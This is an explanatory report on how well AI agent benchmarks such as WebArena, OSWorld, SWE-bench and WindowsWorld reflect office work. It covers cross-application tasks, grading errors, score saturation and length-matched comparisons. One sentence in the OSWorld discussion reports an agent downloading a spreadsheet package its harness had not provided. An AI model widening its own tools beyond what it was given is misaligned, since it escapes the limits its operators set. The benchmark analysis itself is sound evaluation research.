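# Realism gaps in agent benchmarks: single-application tasks and cross-application work

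## What agent benchmarks measure and what realism means

An AI agent is an AI model that acts in software over many steps. It clicks, types, runs code or calls tools, looks at the result, and continues until it decides it has finished. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of automatically scored tasks that researchers use to compare agents and track their progress. Three of the best known are WebArena, which tests agents on websites; OSWorld, which tests them on a desktop computer; and SWE-bench, which tests them on repairing or extending existing software. Most of these tasks are short and stay within one program or one code repository (the folder that holds a software project's files and their history), and little happens on the machine except what the agent does. People at work move information between programs while messages and pop-ups arrive. This difference makes the scores misleading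 only if agents perform better or worse under working conditions, which has to be tested.

### The parts of a test

Each task begins from a starting state, with certain files in place and certain windows open. The agent gets an instruction in ordinary language and a first observation, such as a screenshot, and replies with an action. A program called the harness passes observations to the model, carries out its actions and enforces limits, including the step budget, which is the maximum number of actions the agent may take. When the agent stops or the budget runs out, a grading program inspects what the agent has left behind. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls one attempt at a task a trial and the full record of it a transcript. Its engineers run several trials of each task because a model's output varies from run to run.

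*OSWORLD*, by Xie, Zhang and colleagues, describes this loop formally. At step t the computer is in a state sₜ, which the agent sees only in part, through an observation oₜ. The agent picks an action aₜ, and a transition function T gives the next state, sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ). At the end a reward function returns 1 for success, a fraction for partial success and 0 for failure. An agent that correctly recognises an impossible task also earns the reward. Researchers summarise benchmark results in one of two ways. Binary completion is the share of tasks in which every required condition holds, while a partial score is the average share of a task's checkpoints that the agent meets, whether or not it finishes the task.

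### One task from start to score

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, illustrates OSWorld with the task "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please." Before the agent starts, the harness starts a virtual machine, a computer that runs as a program on another computer, and returns it to a saved snapshot. The harness then copies a presentation onto the machine and opens it in LibreOffice Impress, a free alternative to PowerPoint.

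The agent then receives the instruction and a screenshot. In some set-ups it also gets the accessibility tree, a text list of the buttons, menus and other elements on the screen with their positions. It answers with a line of Python that moves the mouse or presses keys. The harness runs the line and returns a new screenshot. The agent is thus working in a graphical interface (GUI), the windows, buttons and menus that a person sees, rather than at a command line.

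According to LibreOffice's *Duplicate Slide* help page, the command puts the copy directly after the current slide. If an agent is asked to duplicate the last two slides, A and B, and does so one at a time, it ends up with A, A, B, B, when the user may well have wanted A, B, A, B.

*OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) specifies the order of the slides, with both originals first and then both copies. It also gives agents ready-made tools to use instead of clicks, and lists one agent's eight actions. The agent counted the slides, then tried to duplicate the last one but failed because it gave the wrong target position. It counted the slides again and repeated the same command, which failed again. Its fifth and sixth actions inserted the two copies, the seventh saved the file, and the eighth ended the run with the status "success".

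That status is the agent's own judgment and does not decide the score. For office documents, OSWorld's graders mostly fetch the final file and compare it with a reference file, or check particular properties in it. In one spreadsheet record from a later version of OSWorld, hosted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, the grader presses Ctrl+S before making the comparison, so an agent does not fail for forgetting to save. As Epoch AI points out, nothing the agent does along the way counts toward the score. The two failed commands in the slide task therefore only used up steps. Xie and colleagues allowed 15 steps in their experiments, and the prompt in the Hugging Face records allows 200.

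### How WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench run a task

In *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working copies of four kinds of website: a shop, a Reddit-style forum, a GitLab site where programmers store and discuss code, and the administration pages of an online store. They chose these four after reviewing about 200 examples from their own browsing histories, and they filled the copies with data from real sites. The benchmark also includes a map, a calculator, a notepad and a copy of Wikipedia. Everything runs on the tester's own machines, and a script resets the sites to the same starting state. The agent sees the address, the open tabs and the current page, and it can click, type, scroll, switch tabs or go to another address. If the task is a question, the grader compares the agent's answer with a stored one, sometimes using a language model to judge whether the two mean the same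 thing. If the task changes something, a program inspects the site. For example, if the task is to ask a forum whether one needs a car in New York, the program checks that the newest post is in the New York section and contains the expected words.

OSWorld gives the agent a whole desktop. Its main version runs the Linux system Ubuntu with a browser, an email program, a media player, an image editor, a code editor and the LibreOffice suite, and the agent controls them with the same mouse and keyboard operations as a person. Xie and colleagues added the special actions WAIT, FAIL (for a task the agent judges impossible) and DONE. Many tasks begin partway through the work, with a document already open, because people often ask for help at that point. A task-specific script then checks a file, a setting, the browser's cookies or whatever else the instruction concerned. Since the benchmark's release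 in 2024, XLANG, the University of Hong Kong lab behind it, has announced on its *OSWorld* site a major repair, OSWorld-Verified, in July 2025 and a successor, OSWorld 2.0, in June 2026, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the version.

Each task in *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) starts from a snapshot of a Python project. The instruction is an issue, a bug report or feature request that a user filed on the code-hosting site GitHub. The model must produce a patch, a file that specifies which lines of code to change. The projects average 438,000 lines, and the programmers' own fixes changed about 33 on average. The grader applies the patch and runs tests that the model has not seen. At least one of them failed before the original programmer's fix and passed after it, and it must also pass with the model's patch. A median of 51 further tests check that the patch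 has not broken anything else. In the first experiments, a search program chose which files to show the model, and the model returned a single patch, but the format equally suits an agent that explores the repository and runs code.

### Three realism gaps

A realism gap is a difference between benchmark and working conditions that could make a score a poor guide to performance at work. Three kinds matter here, and a benchmark can have one without the others.

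In a single-application task, the agent can do everything inside one program, website or repository. A cross-application task requires it to carry information or files between two or more. SWE-bench is the clearest example of the first kind. The agent receives a written issue and the right repository, whereas a programmer at work might first have to piece the problem together from a chat thread, a customer's screenshot and a log file.

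The rarity of cross-application tasks is a property of a benchmark's mix of tasks. OSWorld contains such tasks, but they made up 27% of the original set, so the overall score mostly reflects the other tasks. In one cross-application task, the agent must take the charts out of documents attached to an email and upload them to Google Drive. Suppose that an agent succeeds on a share p of single-application tasks and a share q of cross-application tasks. Suppose also that cross-application tasks make up a share b of the benchmark and a share w of the work. Other things being equal, the benchmark then overstates success at work by (w − b)(p − q). With b at 27% and invented values of 60% for w, 80% for p and 60% for q, the overstatement is 6.6 percentage points. If agents did equally well on both kinds of task, it would be zero. If a benchmark has no cross-application tasks, q remains unknown,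 and reweighting the results cannot reveal it.

The absence of interruptions concerns the agent's working conditions, whatever the task. An interruption is an event that the task did not ask for and no attacker caused, such as a pop-up, a notification, a delay or a window that takes the keyboard focus. Zhou and colleagues define WebArena's transition function as deterministic, so the present state and the agent's action fix the next state completely, and no colleague can change a file halfway through. In the Hugging Face record of OSWorld's chart task, the set-up opens Google News and X in the browser, although the task needs neither. Those tabs are open from the start, so the agent can observe them before it acts. A dialog box that appears while the agent is typing tests whether it notices that its last observation is out of date.

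### Realism and difficulty

A task's difficulty is how likely an agent or a person is to fail it. Xie and colleagues used the time a person needs as a rough measure of difficulty, and their student testers completed about 85% of the tasks that take under a minute and about 50% of those that take over three minutes. A task's realism is whether anyone would ask for it in the circumstances the benchmark sets up, which completion time does not measure.

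WebArena gives an example of a task that is fairly hard but not very realistic. Zhou and colleagues encouraged its task writers to add constraints that would make the tasks more unusual, and gave "create a Reddit account identical to my GitLab one" as a model. The agent has to find the details on one site and enter them into a different form on another, which is harder than ordinary registration. Few people will ever need this done, so a task can cross between applications and still be unrealistic.

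One of Jia and colleagues' examples is at the other end. A user wants a picture of a receipt saved to the desktop as a PDF, a common chore when claiming expenses. The agent took four actions: it guessed the wrong filename, listed the folder, converted the right file and stopped.

Distinguishing realism from difficulty matters most when agents score low on a new, more realistic benchmark, because its tasks may simply be longer. For example, the WebArena instruction "Fork metaseq" asks an agent to make its own copy of one code repository. Changing it to "Fork all repos from Facebook" makes the task much more laborious without obviously making it more realistic. High scores can lead to the opposite mistake of assuming that an agent that succeeds at realistic tasks can also do difficult ones. In Epoch AI's view, saturation of OSWorld, the point at which the best agents score so high that the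 benchmark no longer separates them, would mean that a model can carry out simple, realistic tasks in common open-source programs on Linux.

### Why designers isolate tasks

Designers had good reasons to isolate benchmarks from the outside world. To compare two agents, or the same agent a year apart, a tester has to run them in the same situation, which requires a state that a script can restore. Zhou and colleagues avoided live websites because the sites block automated visitors with CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to tell people from programs) and change their content and configuration without notice. Epoch AI estimates that roughly 10% of OSWorld's tasks depend on live web data. In one, the agent has to look for a cheap New York hotel on TripAdvisor. The grader checks for elements at exact positions in the page's code, so a redesign of the site would make the task impossible to pass. XLANG also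 allows testers to leave out eight tasks that use Google Drive, because network changes can disrupt their set-up. These include the chart task, so omitting them to make results more repeatable also removes some cross-application work.

Automatic grading further narrows the choice of tasks. Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. They kept only those that programmers had accepted and that resolved an issue, changed the project's tests, installed without errors, and made at least one failing test pass. That left 2,294, about one in forty. These are real programming tasks, but the selection excludes work that doesn't produce tests, which includes a good deal of useful software work.

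Cross-application tasks also take more work to create. Xie and colleagues spent 650 hours on 268 single-application tasks and 750 hours on 101 cross-application ones, or about two and a half hours per task against nearly seven and a half. They easily found descriptions of single-application tasks in forums and tutorials, but descriptions of tasks that coordinate several programs were "scarce", so they had to combine or invent many of these themselves. The scarcity probably reflects what people write tutorials about more than what they do all day. Maintenance adds to the work. XLANG reports that about ten people spent roughly two months on the 2025 repair, going through more than 300 pieces of feedback. After its review, Epoch AI thought that a computer-use benchmark is hard to make both realistic and rigorous, which seems fair.

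### From a score to performance at work

Predicting an agent's performance at work from its benchmark score assumes that it will complete about the same share of comparable tasks in both settings. This assumption fails if the work includes many tasks of a kind that the benchmark omits or underweights, and agents do worse on them. It also fails if agents do worse on the same tasks under different conditions, or if a grader passes results that an employer would send back.

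A difference between benchmark conditions and working conditions is not enough to establish a realism gap. OSWorld runs on Linux and most offices do not, but Epoch AI suspects that this matters little, since skills seem to carry over between operating systems to some extent and developers probably train on all of them. Some differences may even make benchmarks harder than work. The prompt in the Hugging Face records tells the agent that nobody will be watching and that it should not ask for confirmation, whereas an office assistant who was unsure about the order of the copied slides could ask.

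The cleanest way to test whether a condition matters is a paired design, in which researchers run the same tasks with and without one change. Xie and colleagues did this with 28 tasks on which their best set-up succeeded about half the time. When they moved the windows, shrank them or covered them with irrelevant programs, success dropped to between 15% and 37%. They tested 2024 agents on few tasks, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current models. But because the tasks stayed the same, their content and length cannot explain the drop.

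Benchmark scores that overstate how well agents perform at work may still rank them correctly, if working conditions lower every agent's results by a similar amount. That ranking is enough for choosing between two products. Someone deciding whether to let an agent do a job unsupervised also needs to know how well it will perform in those conditions.

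## What the tasks in WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench contain

The tasks in WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench are mostly narrow, and most tasks in OSWorld and WebArena take a person a few minutes at most. The figures vary somewhat with the method of counting. Epoch AI has read through OSWorld's tasks, while the evidence for WebArena and SWE-bench comes from counts of tasks by website or subject and from the designers' accounts of their choices.

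### Epoch AI's reading of OSWorld

Epoch AI reviewed the 361 tasks that remain when testers leave out the eight that use Google Drive. For every task, one reviewer judged whether an agent could complete it with only a terminal (a window for typed commands), whether scripts could replace much of the clicking, and whether the task contained a serious error. A second reviewer gave an opinion on a random sample. The percentages are based on these two people's judgments and reflect how often they agreed, and most are round numbers.

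For task length, the reviewers relied on *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025), which lists the fewest clicks, text entries and key presses a person would need for each task. Two computer science graduate students checked each other's lists, and the team carried out the actions to confirm that OSWorld's graders accepted the results. Most tasks need fewer than ten actions, and the median is six. In a typical six-action task, the agent has to fill the background of an open image with green and leave the object in front unchanged. About 12% of tasks need more than 20 actions, and 5% need more than 50. One of the longest, marking a class's multiple-choice exams and entering the results in a spreadsheet, takes 104.

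Abhyankar and colleagues also grouped actions that a person could perform without looking at the screen again, such as clicking on a cell, typing a formula and filling the column. Grouping cuts the average spreadsheet task from 13.6 steps to 5.9. A task that needs only a few looks at the screen has few points at which something unexpected could appear.

These counts assume a person with a mouse and keyboard, but an agent may use a different method. Epoch AI judged that a terminal alone is enough for about 15% of the tasks. In some of these, the user asks for the command line, for example to force a frozen program to close. Others, such as installing an extension in a code editor, can be done equally well through menus or with one typed command. In a further 30% of tasks, the designers intended the agent to use the graphical interface, but scripts can do much of the work. One such task is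 to fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it. Once the agent finds out which spreadsheet is open, it can do this with a few lines of Python.

Nearly half of OSWorld requires little or no clicking. On the official leaderboard, agents with tools for running code score considerably higher than those that can only click and type. The reviewers saw Claude Sonnet 4 download a package for editing spreadsheets when its harness had given it no such tools. Although an employer may not care how a spreadsheet gets filled in, a high score earned with scripts is weaker evidence about software that an agent can only operate by clicking, which could include an insurer's claims portal or an old payroll program. Scripts also make it harder to distinguish single-application from cross-application tasks, since a script can copy figures from a document into a spreadsheet without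 opening either program.

About 10% of OSWorld's tasks contain serious errors, which Epoch AI considers normal for an AI benchmark. These errors can make the grading too strict or too lenient. One task asks for hire cars at Boston's airport from the 10th to the 11th of the month, but the grader also requires a time of noon, which the instruction never mentions. In another, the user complains that the cells of a spreadsheet are too big and asks the agent to "zoom out a little bit". The grader accepts any zoom level below the starting 260%, even an unreadable 10%.

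Some OSWorld instructions are also ambiguous. In one task the agent must "align the first textbox on slide 3 to the right", which could mean moving the box or moving the text inside it. One reviewer thought this fatally ambiguous. The other thought it naturally meant the text, which is what the grader checks. The reviewers found that such instructions troubled people less if they knew the conventions for slides or code. They reasoned that ambiguity could spoil at most 28% of tasks, because human testers had passed the other 72%. Managers give vague instructions too, so OSWorld is fairly realistic in this respect, but an agent can lose points for a reasonable guess even when it operates the software well.

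The tasks have also changed over time. The July 2025 repair altered most of the instructions and graders, and XLANG has since changed about another 10% of the instructions. If faults made the earlier versions harder, some of the rise in scores comes from better tasks rather than better agents. The roughly 10% of tasks that depend on live websites can also change when those sites do. They are the only part of OSWorld exposed to outside changes, but a website redesign mostly affects comparisons between runs months apart and rarely tests whether an agent can cope with a change in the middle of a task.

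### How many tasks cross between applications

Published figures for OSWorld's cross-application tasks appear inconsistent. Xie and colleagues put 101 of their 369 tasks (27.4%) in a multi-application category. Epoch AI gives the share as "about one-third". *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), XLANG's paper on the successor benchmark, gives an average of 1.35 applications per task for the original.

The average of 1.35 applications per task is compatible with both shares, 27.4% and one-third. Every task uses at least one application, so if a share m of the tasks uses more than one, and those tasks use k on average, the average over all tasks is 1 + m(k − 1). For this to equal 1.35, k must be about 2.3 if m is 27.4%, and about 2.05 if m is one-third, in which case hardly any tasks could use three applications. Since k is at least 2, m cannot be above 35%.

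The difference between 27.4% and one-third probably comes from how the tasks are counted. Leaving out the eight Google Drive tasks cannot explain it, because even if all of them were single-application tasks, the share would rise only to 28%. Xie and colleagues put each task in a single category. Epoch AI gives the example of downloading a file and processing it in another program, which might also describe some tasks that the designers placed under one application. The counting rule can also change the share in OSWorld 2.0, where 64.8% of tasks need two or more applications or services based on the instructions and set-up, but 75.9% do if the programs that agents opened during their runs are included. For the original OSWorld, the 101 tasks are the most reliable count because they form a fixed list that anyone can check.

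*WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares its own Windows tasks with earlier benchmarks, including two for Android phones, AndroidWorld and SPA-Bench. It attributes the 27.4% for OSWorld to a set of 49 Windows tasks, but no whole number of tasks out of 49 gives that percentage, and the figure matches OSWorld's main Ubuntu set. *OS-MAP* (2025) combines 296 tasks from OSWorld with 138 new ones. *WebChoreArena* (2025) presents more laborious tasks on WebArena's four main sites, and *Beyond Browsing* (2024) counts WebArena's own tasks by site.

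| Benchmark | Tasks | Share that needs more than one application or site | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 812 | 5.9% | *Beyond Browsing* |
| AndroidWorld | 116 | 9.5% | Li and colleagues |
| SPA-Bench | 340 | 11.8% | Li and colleagues |
| WebChoreArena | 532 | 12.2% | *WebChoreArena* |
| OSWorld | 369 | 27.4% | Xie and colleagues |
| OS-MAP | 434 | 35.7% | *OS-MAP* |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 108 | 64.8% | *OSWorld 2.0* |
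| WindowsWorld | 181 | 77.9% | Li and colleagues |

SWE-bench would come first in the table, with no cross-application tasks, because each of its tasks stays inside one repository. The figures are not strictly comparable, because a website in WebArena and a desktop program are different units. Even so, OSWorld has a larger share of cross-application tasks than the other older benchmarks here, so criticism that it is too narrow applies even more to them.

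### What WebArena's sites leave out

Cross-site tasks make up 5.9% of WebArena, or 48 of 812. *SkillAny* (2026), which used only the single-site tasks, lists 764 of them, so the two counts agree. An agent could fail all 48 cross-site tasks and still score 94%. These tasks may also be less varied than 48 separately written tasks, because Zhou and colleagues produced the benchmark by filling in 241 templates, with an average of 3.3 tasks each. At that rate, the cross-site tasks would come from about 15 templates.

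WebArena's designers wanted tasks that cross between sites. They let agents keep several tabs open, which they say no earlier web environment had considered. They also chose forum sections about cities in the north-eastern United States, the region their map covers, so that tasks could combine the forum and the map. In their main example, the agent finds Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, works out an efficient route on the map and writes the route into a file on GitLab. Very few of the 812 tasks are like this. In most, the agent has to answer a question using one site ("When was the last time I bought shampoo"), find a certain page, or make a single change, such as deleting a scammer's reviews.

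People also finish WebArena tasks quickly. Xie and colleagues timed students on 100 of them and found a median of 35 seconds, compared with 112 seconds for OSWorld tasks. Zhou and colleagues call the WebArena tasks "long-horizon", a term that suited the agents of 2023 better than it suits office work.

WebArena has no email, calendar, team chat or shared documents, which much office work depends on. Its sites were chosen based on the browsing histories of a few academic computer scientists, which don't cover anything done outside a browser. The sites contain plenty of data, including about 90,000 products in the shop, over 127,000 posts from some 660,000 users on the forum, and 300 repositories in GitLab. But none of those users posts, replies or edits anything while the agent is working.

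WebArena also removes some account-related obstacles. A stored cookie signs the agent in at the start, so it doesn't have to deal with an expired session or wait for a login code. The agent also has an owner's full access to the online store's administration pages. Zhou and colleagues note that an employee might have permission to edit products but not customer data. That employee would have to ask a colleague for the data or for access, which is cross-application work.

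### What SWE-bench leaves out of a developer's job

SWE-bench draws its tasks from 12 Python projects. Each task starts with a written description of the problem and ends when the tests have run. The benchmark leaves out the work developers do before and after writing the code, which usually happens in a ticket tracker, a chat program, a review page and a deployment system. Before starting, a developer may have to decide which of several tickets matters most, ask the person who reported a bug what they saw, and search a chat channel to see whether a colleague is already fixing it. Afterward, the developer sends the code to a reviewer, answers comments, revises it, and watches for trouble when the new version goes live.

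The omissions follow from how Jimenez and colleagues built the benchmark. They started from changes that programmers had already accepted, so the discussion and review of each change were over before it became a task. Tests replace the reviewer and can show that the code behaves correctly in the cases they cover, but a project's maintainers may still reject a patch that passes them all.

Most recent scores come from SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench that OpenAI and the benchmark's creators released in 2024. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) explains that the original had overly specific tests, vague problem descriptions and complicated set-up requirements. Removing these flaws made the scores more trustworthy, but it also made the benchmark slightly less like a programmer's job, which regularly involves vague bug reports and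 software that is hard to install.

It is also close to saturation. In the first experiments in 2023, the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues in the original benchmark. The *Claude Opus 4.8* page of gentic.news' AI model tracker lists Opus 4.8 at 88.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 6.4 points behind the leader, Claude Fable 5, which implies a score of 95% for Fable 5. The comparison is rough because the two versions contain different selections of issues, but the difference is large enough to show that scores have clearly risen.

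Developers have begun to report other tests instead. The results tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement of September 2026 omit SWE-bench Verified but include Terminal-Bench 4.0, where the model scored 57.9%, and the main set of FrontierCode, where it scored 53.3%. For FrontierCode, OpenAI told the model to follow the repository's conventions, avoid unrelated changes and aim for "clean, mergeable code". These instructions are closer to what a reviewer would look for, although the work still takes place in a repository.

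### Which kinds of work the benchmarks cover

The audits so far compare benchmarks with an informal picture of office work. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) instead compares 43 benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with employment statistics. It uses O\*NET, a US government database of 1,016 occupations and the activities they involve. The researchers gave GPT-5 each task's instruction and a list of job domains and skills, and asked which ones the task involved.

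To limit the cost, the researchers classified a sample of 10,288 tasks. For large benchmarks, they drew tasks five at a time until further batches added almost no new categories. Two people checked the classification of 90 examples by hand, and their agreement with the model was about 90% for both domains and skills.

The tasks were concentrated in computer and mathematical work, mostly programming, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Some other fields received little attention even though people do most of the work on computers. The study estimates that 88% of management work is digital, but only 1.4% of the benchmark examples concern it. For legal work the figures are 70% and 0.3%, and for architecture and engineering 71% and 0.7%. The tasks mostly required getting information and working with computers, and few involved dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

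Wang and colleagues also measured how many of the 23 broad job families in their scheme each benchmark covers. SWE-bench covers three (13.0%), OSWorld seven (30.4%) and WebArena nine (39.1%). This is a lenient measure, because a single matching task is enough for a family to count as covered. WebArena covers more families than OSWorld despite having far fewer cross-application tasks, so variety of subject matter is evidently separate from movement between applications.

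The researchers attribute the skew to convenience, since designers favour work that is easy to describe and check. SWE-bench's task selection is consistent with this explanation, but the study did not test it. The model saw only the instructions, so it could miss activities that a task requires but doesn't mention. The study also counted tasks rather than measuring how much developers rely on each benchmark, and a small benchmark that many companies report may influence agents more than a large one that few use.

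### What high scores on OSWorld show

OSWorld's scores have risen almost as sharply as SWE-bench's. On 7 August 2026, an agent from the company Intelligence Indeed ranked first with 90.2% on Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of XLANG's official results. That agent could run code as well as click. Among models without code tools or an accessibility tree, Claude Fable 5 led with 86.0%, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 83.4%. At the end of July 2025, the best general-purpose model in the same category was Claude Sonnet 4, with 43.9%. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) also reports that the leading agents scored above 85% in July 2026.

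The 2026 scores are all well above the human baseline of 72.36%. The first leaderboard result to pass it, 72.6% in December 2025, came from a system that made ten attempts at each task, but systems now pass it comfortably with one attempt per task. The baseline is modest because Xie and colleagues recruited computer science students who had basic computer skills but had not used the programs before. They also tested the students on the 2024 tasks, before the repair. Epoch AI assumes that some of the students' failures came from unclear instructions, lack of motivation and broken tasks. The comparison therefore shows that the best agents outperform novices using the software for the first time. A bookkeeper who uses a spreadsheet every day would probably score higher than 72%, especially on the corrected tasks, but these studies include no such comparison.

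The benchmark is also becoming less useful for ranking the top models. The 2.6 points between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 amount to about nine tasks, and each model had only one run. When XLANG ran another model, Holo3, twice, its scores had a standard deviation of 2.2 points. If a tenth of the tasks still have serious errors, some of the remaining failures are due to faulty grading rather than the agents. The highest achievable score is hard to estimate, because overly lenient graders raise it and XLANG may have corrected some of the errors since the audit.

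High OSWorld scores are evidence that agents can do some cross-application work. Suppose that an agent scores 86% overall and that all of its failures are on cross-application tasks, the least favourable case. Those tasks make up 27.4% of the benchmark, so the agent would still complete about 49% of them, because (0.86 − 0.726) / 0.274 ≈ 0.49. An overall score of 90.2% would give 64%. The leading agents can therefore carry information between programs, at least on short tasks, but their overall scores are consistent with completing anywhere from about half to nearly all of the cross-application tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* describes the original tasks as "short and narrow" and says they rarely involve more than one or two applications. Since OSWorld does not deliberately interrupt the agent, its scores are also poor evidence of how well agents handle interruptions.

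### What reading the tasks cannot settle

Reading a benchmark's tasks shows what share of them involves cross-application work, but not how common such work is in offices or how much worse agents do on it.

The high shares in the newer benchmarks, 65% and 78%, don't show how common cross-application work is in offices. For WindowsWorld, Li and colleagues had a language model write tasks for 16 job profiles, and people then screened them. For OSWorld 2.0, a small group of trained annotators produced about 90% of the tasks, with ideas from online discussions, tutorials and their own jobs. In both cases the designers set out to include long or cross-application work, so the shares partly reflect that aim. The occupational study uses employment data, but its categories cover what people work on and which skills they need, not how often they move between applications such as a spreadsheet and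 an inbox.

These gaps may have little effect on scores. SWE-bench leaves out chat threads, but an agent that can read a 400,000-line code base may have no trouble with one. OSWorld has few tasks that need three programs, which would hardly matter if agents handled the third program as well as the first two. To find out, researchers have to run the same agents on tasks with and without these features and compare the results.

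## Single-application and cross-application tasks compared within one benchmark

Agents usually succeed less often on a benchmark's cross-application tasks than on its single-application tasks, in some cases less than half as often. However, cross-application tasks tend to be longer, and every extra step is another chance to fail. In two benchmarks that publish the length of both kinds of task, length alone could account for most or all of the drop. One comparison of equally long tasks suggests that crossing between applications adds difficulty, but it covers few tasks. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest models of late 2026, did as well as people on a small set of workflows that span a computer and a phone.

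### WindowsWorld's four levels

Li and colleagues designed WindowsWorld around this comparison. Its 181 tasks use 17 Windows programs, including Word, Excel, Chrome and the email program Thunderbird. The tasks fall into four levels, and the published percentages work out to 39 tasks at level 1, 80 at level 2, 50 at level 3 and 12 at level 4.

Level 1 tasks use one program. For example, the agent opens a settings file in the code editor VS Code, formats it with the built-in command and saves it. Level 2 tasks follow a linear sequence of steps across two or more programs, such as cropping a logo to a square in Paint and emailing it with a given subject line. Level 3 tasks add decisions or reasoning. In one, the agent has to read the GitHub pages of three graphics and video programs and summarise their main features in a Word document. Level 4 tasks are impossible, for instance because a file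 or web page does not exist, and the agent should say so.

The feasible tasks have about five checkpoints each. For the logo task, these are opening the picture, making it square, saving it under a new name, and attaching it to an email with the right subject. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-Plus, checks the record of each run to decide whether the agent met each checkpoint and whether the final result is correct. Two people also graded 100 runs, which contained 518 checkpoints. Their agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.87 for checkpoints and 0.83 for final results. Most of the model's errors occurred when one window hid another. This probably happens more often in cross-application tasks, but the errors went in both directions, so they are unlikely to explain a large gap between single-application and cross-application results.

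The best agent was Gemini 3 Flash, using a screenshot and the accessibility tree at each step.

| Level | Tasks | Average minimum actions | Step budget | Partial score | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one application | 39 | 9.67 | 15 | 67.5% | 35.9% |
| 2: several applications in sequence | 80 | 18.13 | 25 | 49.2% | 17.5% |
| 3: several applications with reasoning | 50 | 27.81 | 40 | 38.6% | 14.0% |

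The paper's text gives 16.67% for level 3, but no whole number of successes out of 50 tasks produces that figure. The table reports 16.67% for level 4, where the agent completed 2 of 12 tasks, so 14.0% is almost certainly the correct figure for level 3.

Gemini 3 Flash's final success rate halves between level 1 and level 2, from 14 of 39 tasks to 14 of 80. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is wide, from about 1 to 36 percentage points. Two other agents also do worse at level 2. Gemini 3 Pro falls from 41.9% to 9.7%, and Agent S3, a more elaborate harness around Gemini 3 Flash, falls from 30.8% to 16.3%. Gemini 3 Flash's success rate changes much less between level 2 and level 3, even though level 3 tasks are about 50% longer and require more reasoning.

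The levels do not perfectly separate single-application tasks from cross-application ones. One task that Li and colleagues list as level 1 asks the agent to copy a paragraph from a web page into a Notepad file, which takes two programs. If working across programs is harder, such errors would make the measured gap too small.

### How much of the drop length could explain

The simplest way to model the effect of task length is to assume that every step succeeds with the same probability s and that one failed step makes the task fail, so a task of n steps succeeds with probability sⁿ. Gemini 3 Flash completed 35.9% of the level 1 tasks, which need 9.67 actions on average, so s = 0.359^(1/9.67), or about 0.90. At that rate, it should complete about 14.7% of tasks that need 18.13 actions and 5.3% of tasks that need 27.81. This calculation is rough and does not appear in Li and colleagues' paper.

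The agent completed 17.5% of level 2 tasks, somewhat more than the model predicts, and 14.0% of level 3 tasks, much more than it predicts. On these figures, length alone could explain the whole drop.

*MAS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of phone tasks, allows the same calculation. People need an average of 9.27 steps for its 92 single-application tasks and 17.66 for its 47 cross-application tasks, nearly the same ratio as between WindowsWorld's first two levels. The last column below shows predictions based on length alone, which appear in neither paper.

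| Benchmark and agent | Single-application success | Cross-application success | Predicted from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WindowsWorld (levels 1 and 2), Gemini 3 Flash | 35.9% | 17.5% | 14.7% |
| MAS-Bench, T3A | 51.1% | 34.0% | 27.8% |
| MAS-Bench, MobileAgentV2 | 44.6% | 17.0% | 21.5% |
| MAS-Bench, GUI-Owl-7B | 40.2% | 8.5% | 17.6% |

T3A did better than predicted. GUI-Owl-7B, a small model trained to operate graphical interfaces, completed only 4 of the 47 cross-application tasks, compared with about 8 expected from task length. The agents attempted the same tasks, so the added difficulty of cross-application work seems to depend a good deal on the agent.

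The model shows only that length could explain these drops. Real agents notice and correct some of their mistakes. Tasks also vary in difficulty for reasons unrelated to length, which makes average success fall more slowly than sⁿ. In the extreme case, an agent that found half the tasks trivial and the other half impossible would score 50% regardless of task length. If WindowsWorld's tasks vary in this way, the model's prediction for the longer tasks is too low and could hide a real cross-application effect.

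### Tasks of equal length

To address the objection about length, Li and colleagues compared a group of single-application (level 1) tasks that need 10.92 actions on average with a group of cross-application (level 2) tasks that need 11.26. Final success was 46.15% in the first group and 14.29% in the second, and the partial scores were 65.74% and 35.14%. Under the constant-success model, the extra third of an action would lower final success only to about 45%. They conclude that switching between applications and keeping track of their state is the main bottleneck on this benchmark.

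The paper does not say how many tasks were in each group or which agent attempted them, but the percentages limit the possible group sizes. If the agent attempted each task once, 46.15% must be 6 of 13 tasks, 12 of 26, or 18 of 39. It can't be 18 of 39, because a group of 39 would be all of level 1, whose average length is 9.67 actions. The single-application group therefore had 13 or 26 tasks. A success rate of 14.29% is one in seven, so the size of the cross-application group was a multiple of seven. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in this direction about 18% of the time if the results were 6 of 13 and 1 of 7, and about 4% of the time if they were 12 of 26 and 2 of 14.

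The two readings of WindowsWorld conflict because the success rates in these groups don't fit the length model. Given Gemini 3 Flash's 17.5% on all level 2 tasks, the length model predicts about 34% for the short ones, well above the 14.29% in the matched comparison. The single-application tasks in the comparison were slightly longer than usual for level 1, yet the agent's success rate on them was higher than any agent's on the whole level. The number of actions may be a poor predictor of how hard a WindowsWorld task is, in which case length doesn't explain the drop between levels well. It's also possible that the single-application group happened to be easy and the cross-application group hard. The comparison is reasonable evidence for a separate cross-application effect, but the effect could be much smaller than 32 points.

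Tasks matched by length can still differ in other ways. Gemini 3 Flash completed 6 of 15 technical tasks but only 2 of 26 administrative ones. If the single-application tasks included more technical work, such as editing code or running commands, some of the gap between single-application and cross-application tasks would come from the subject matter. Li and colleagues do not break the results down by subject and level together.

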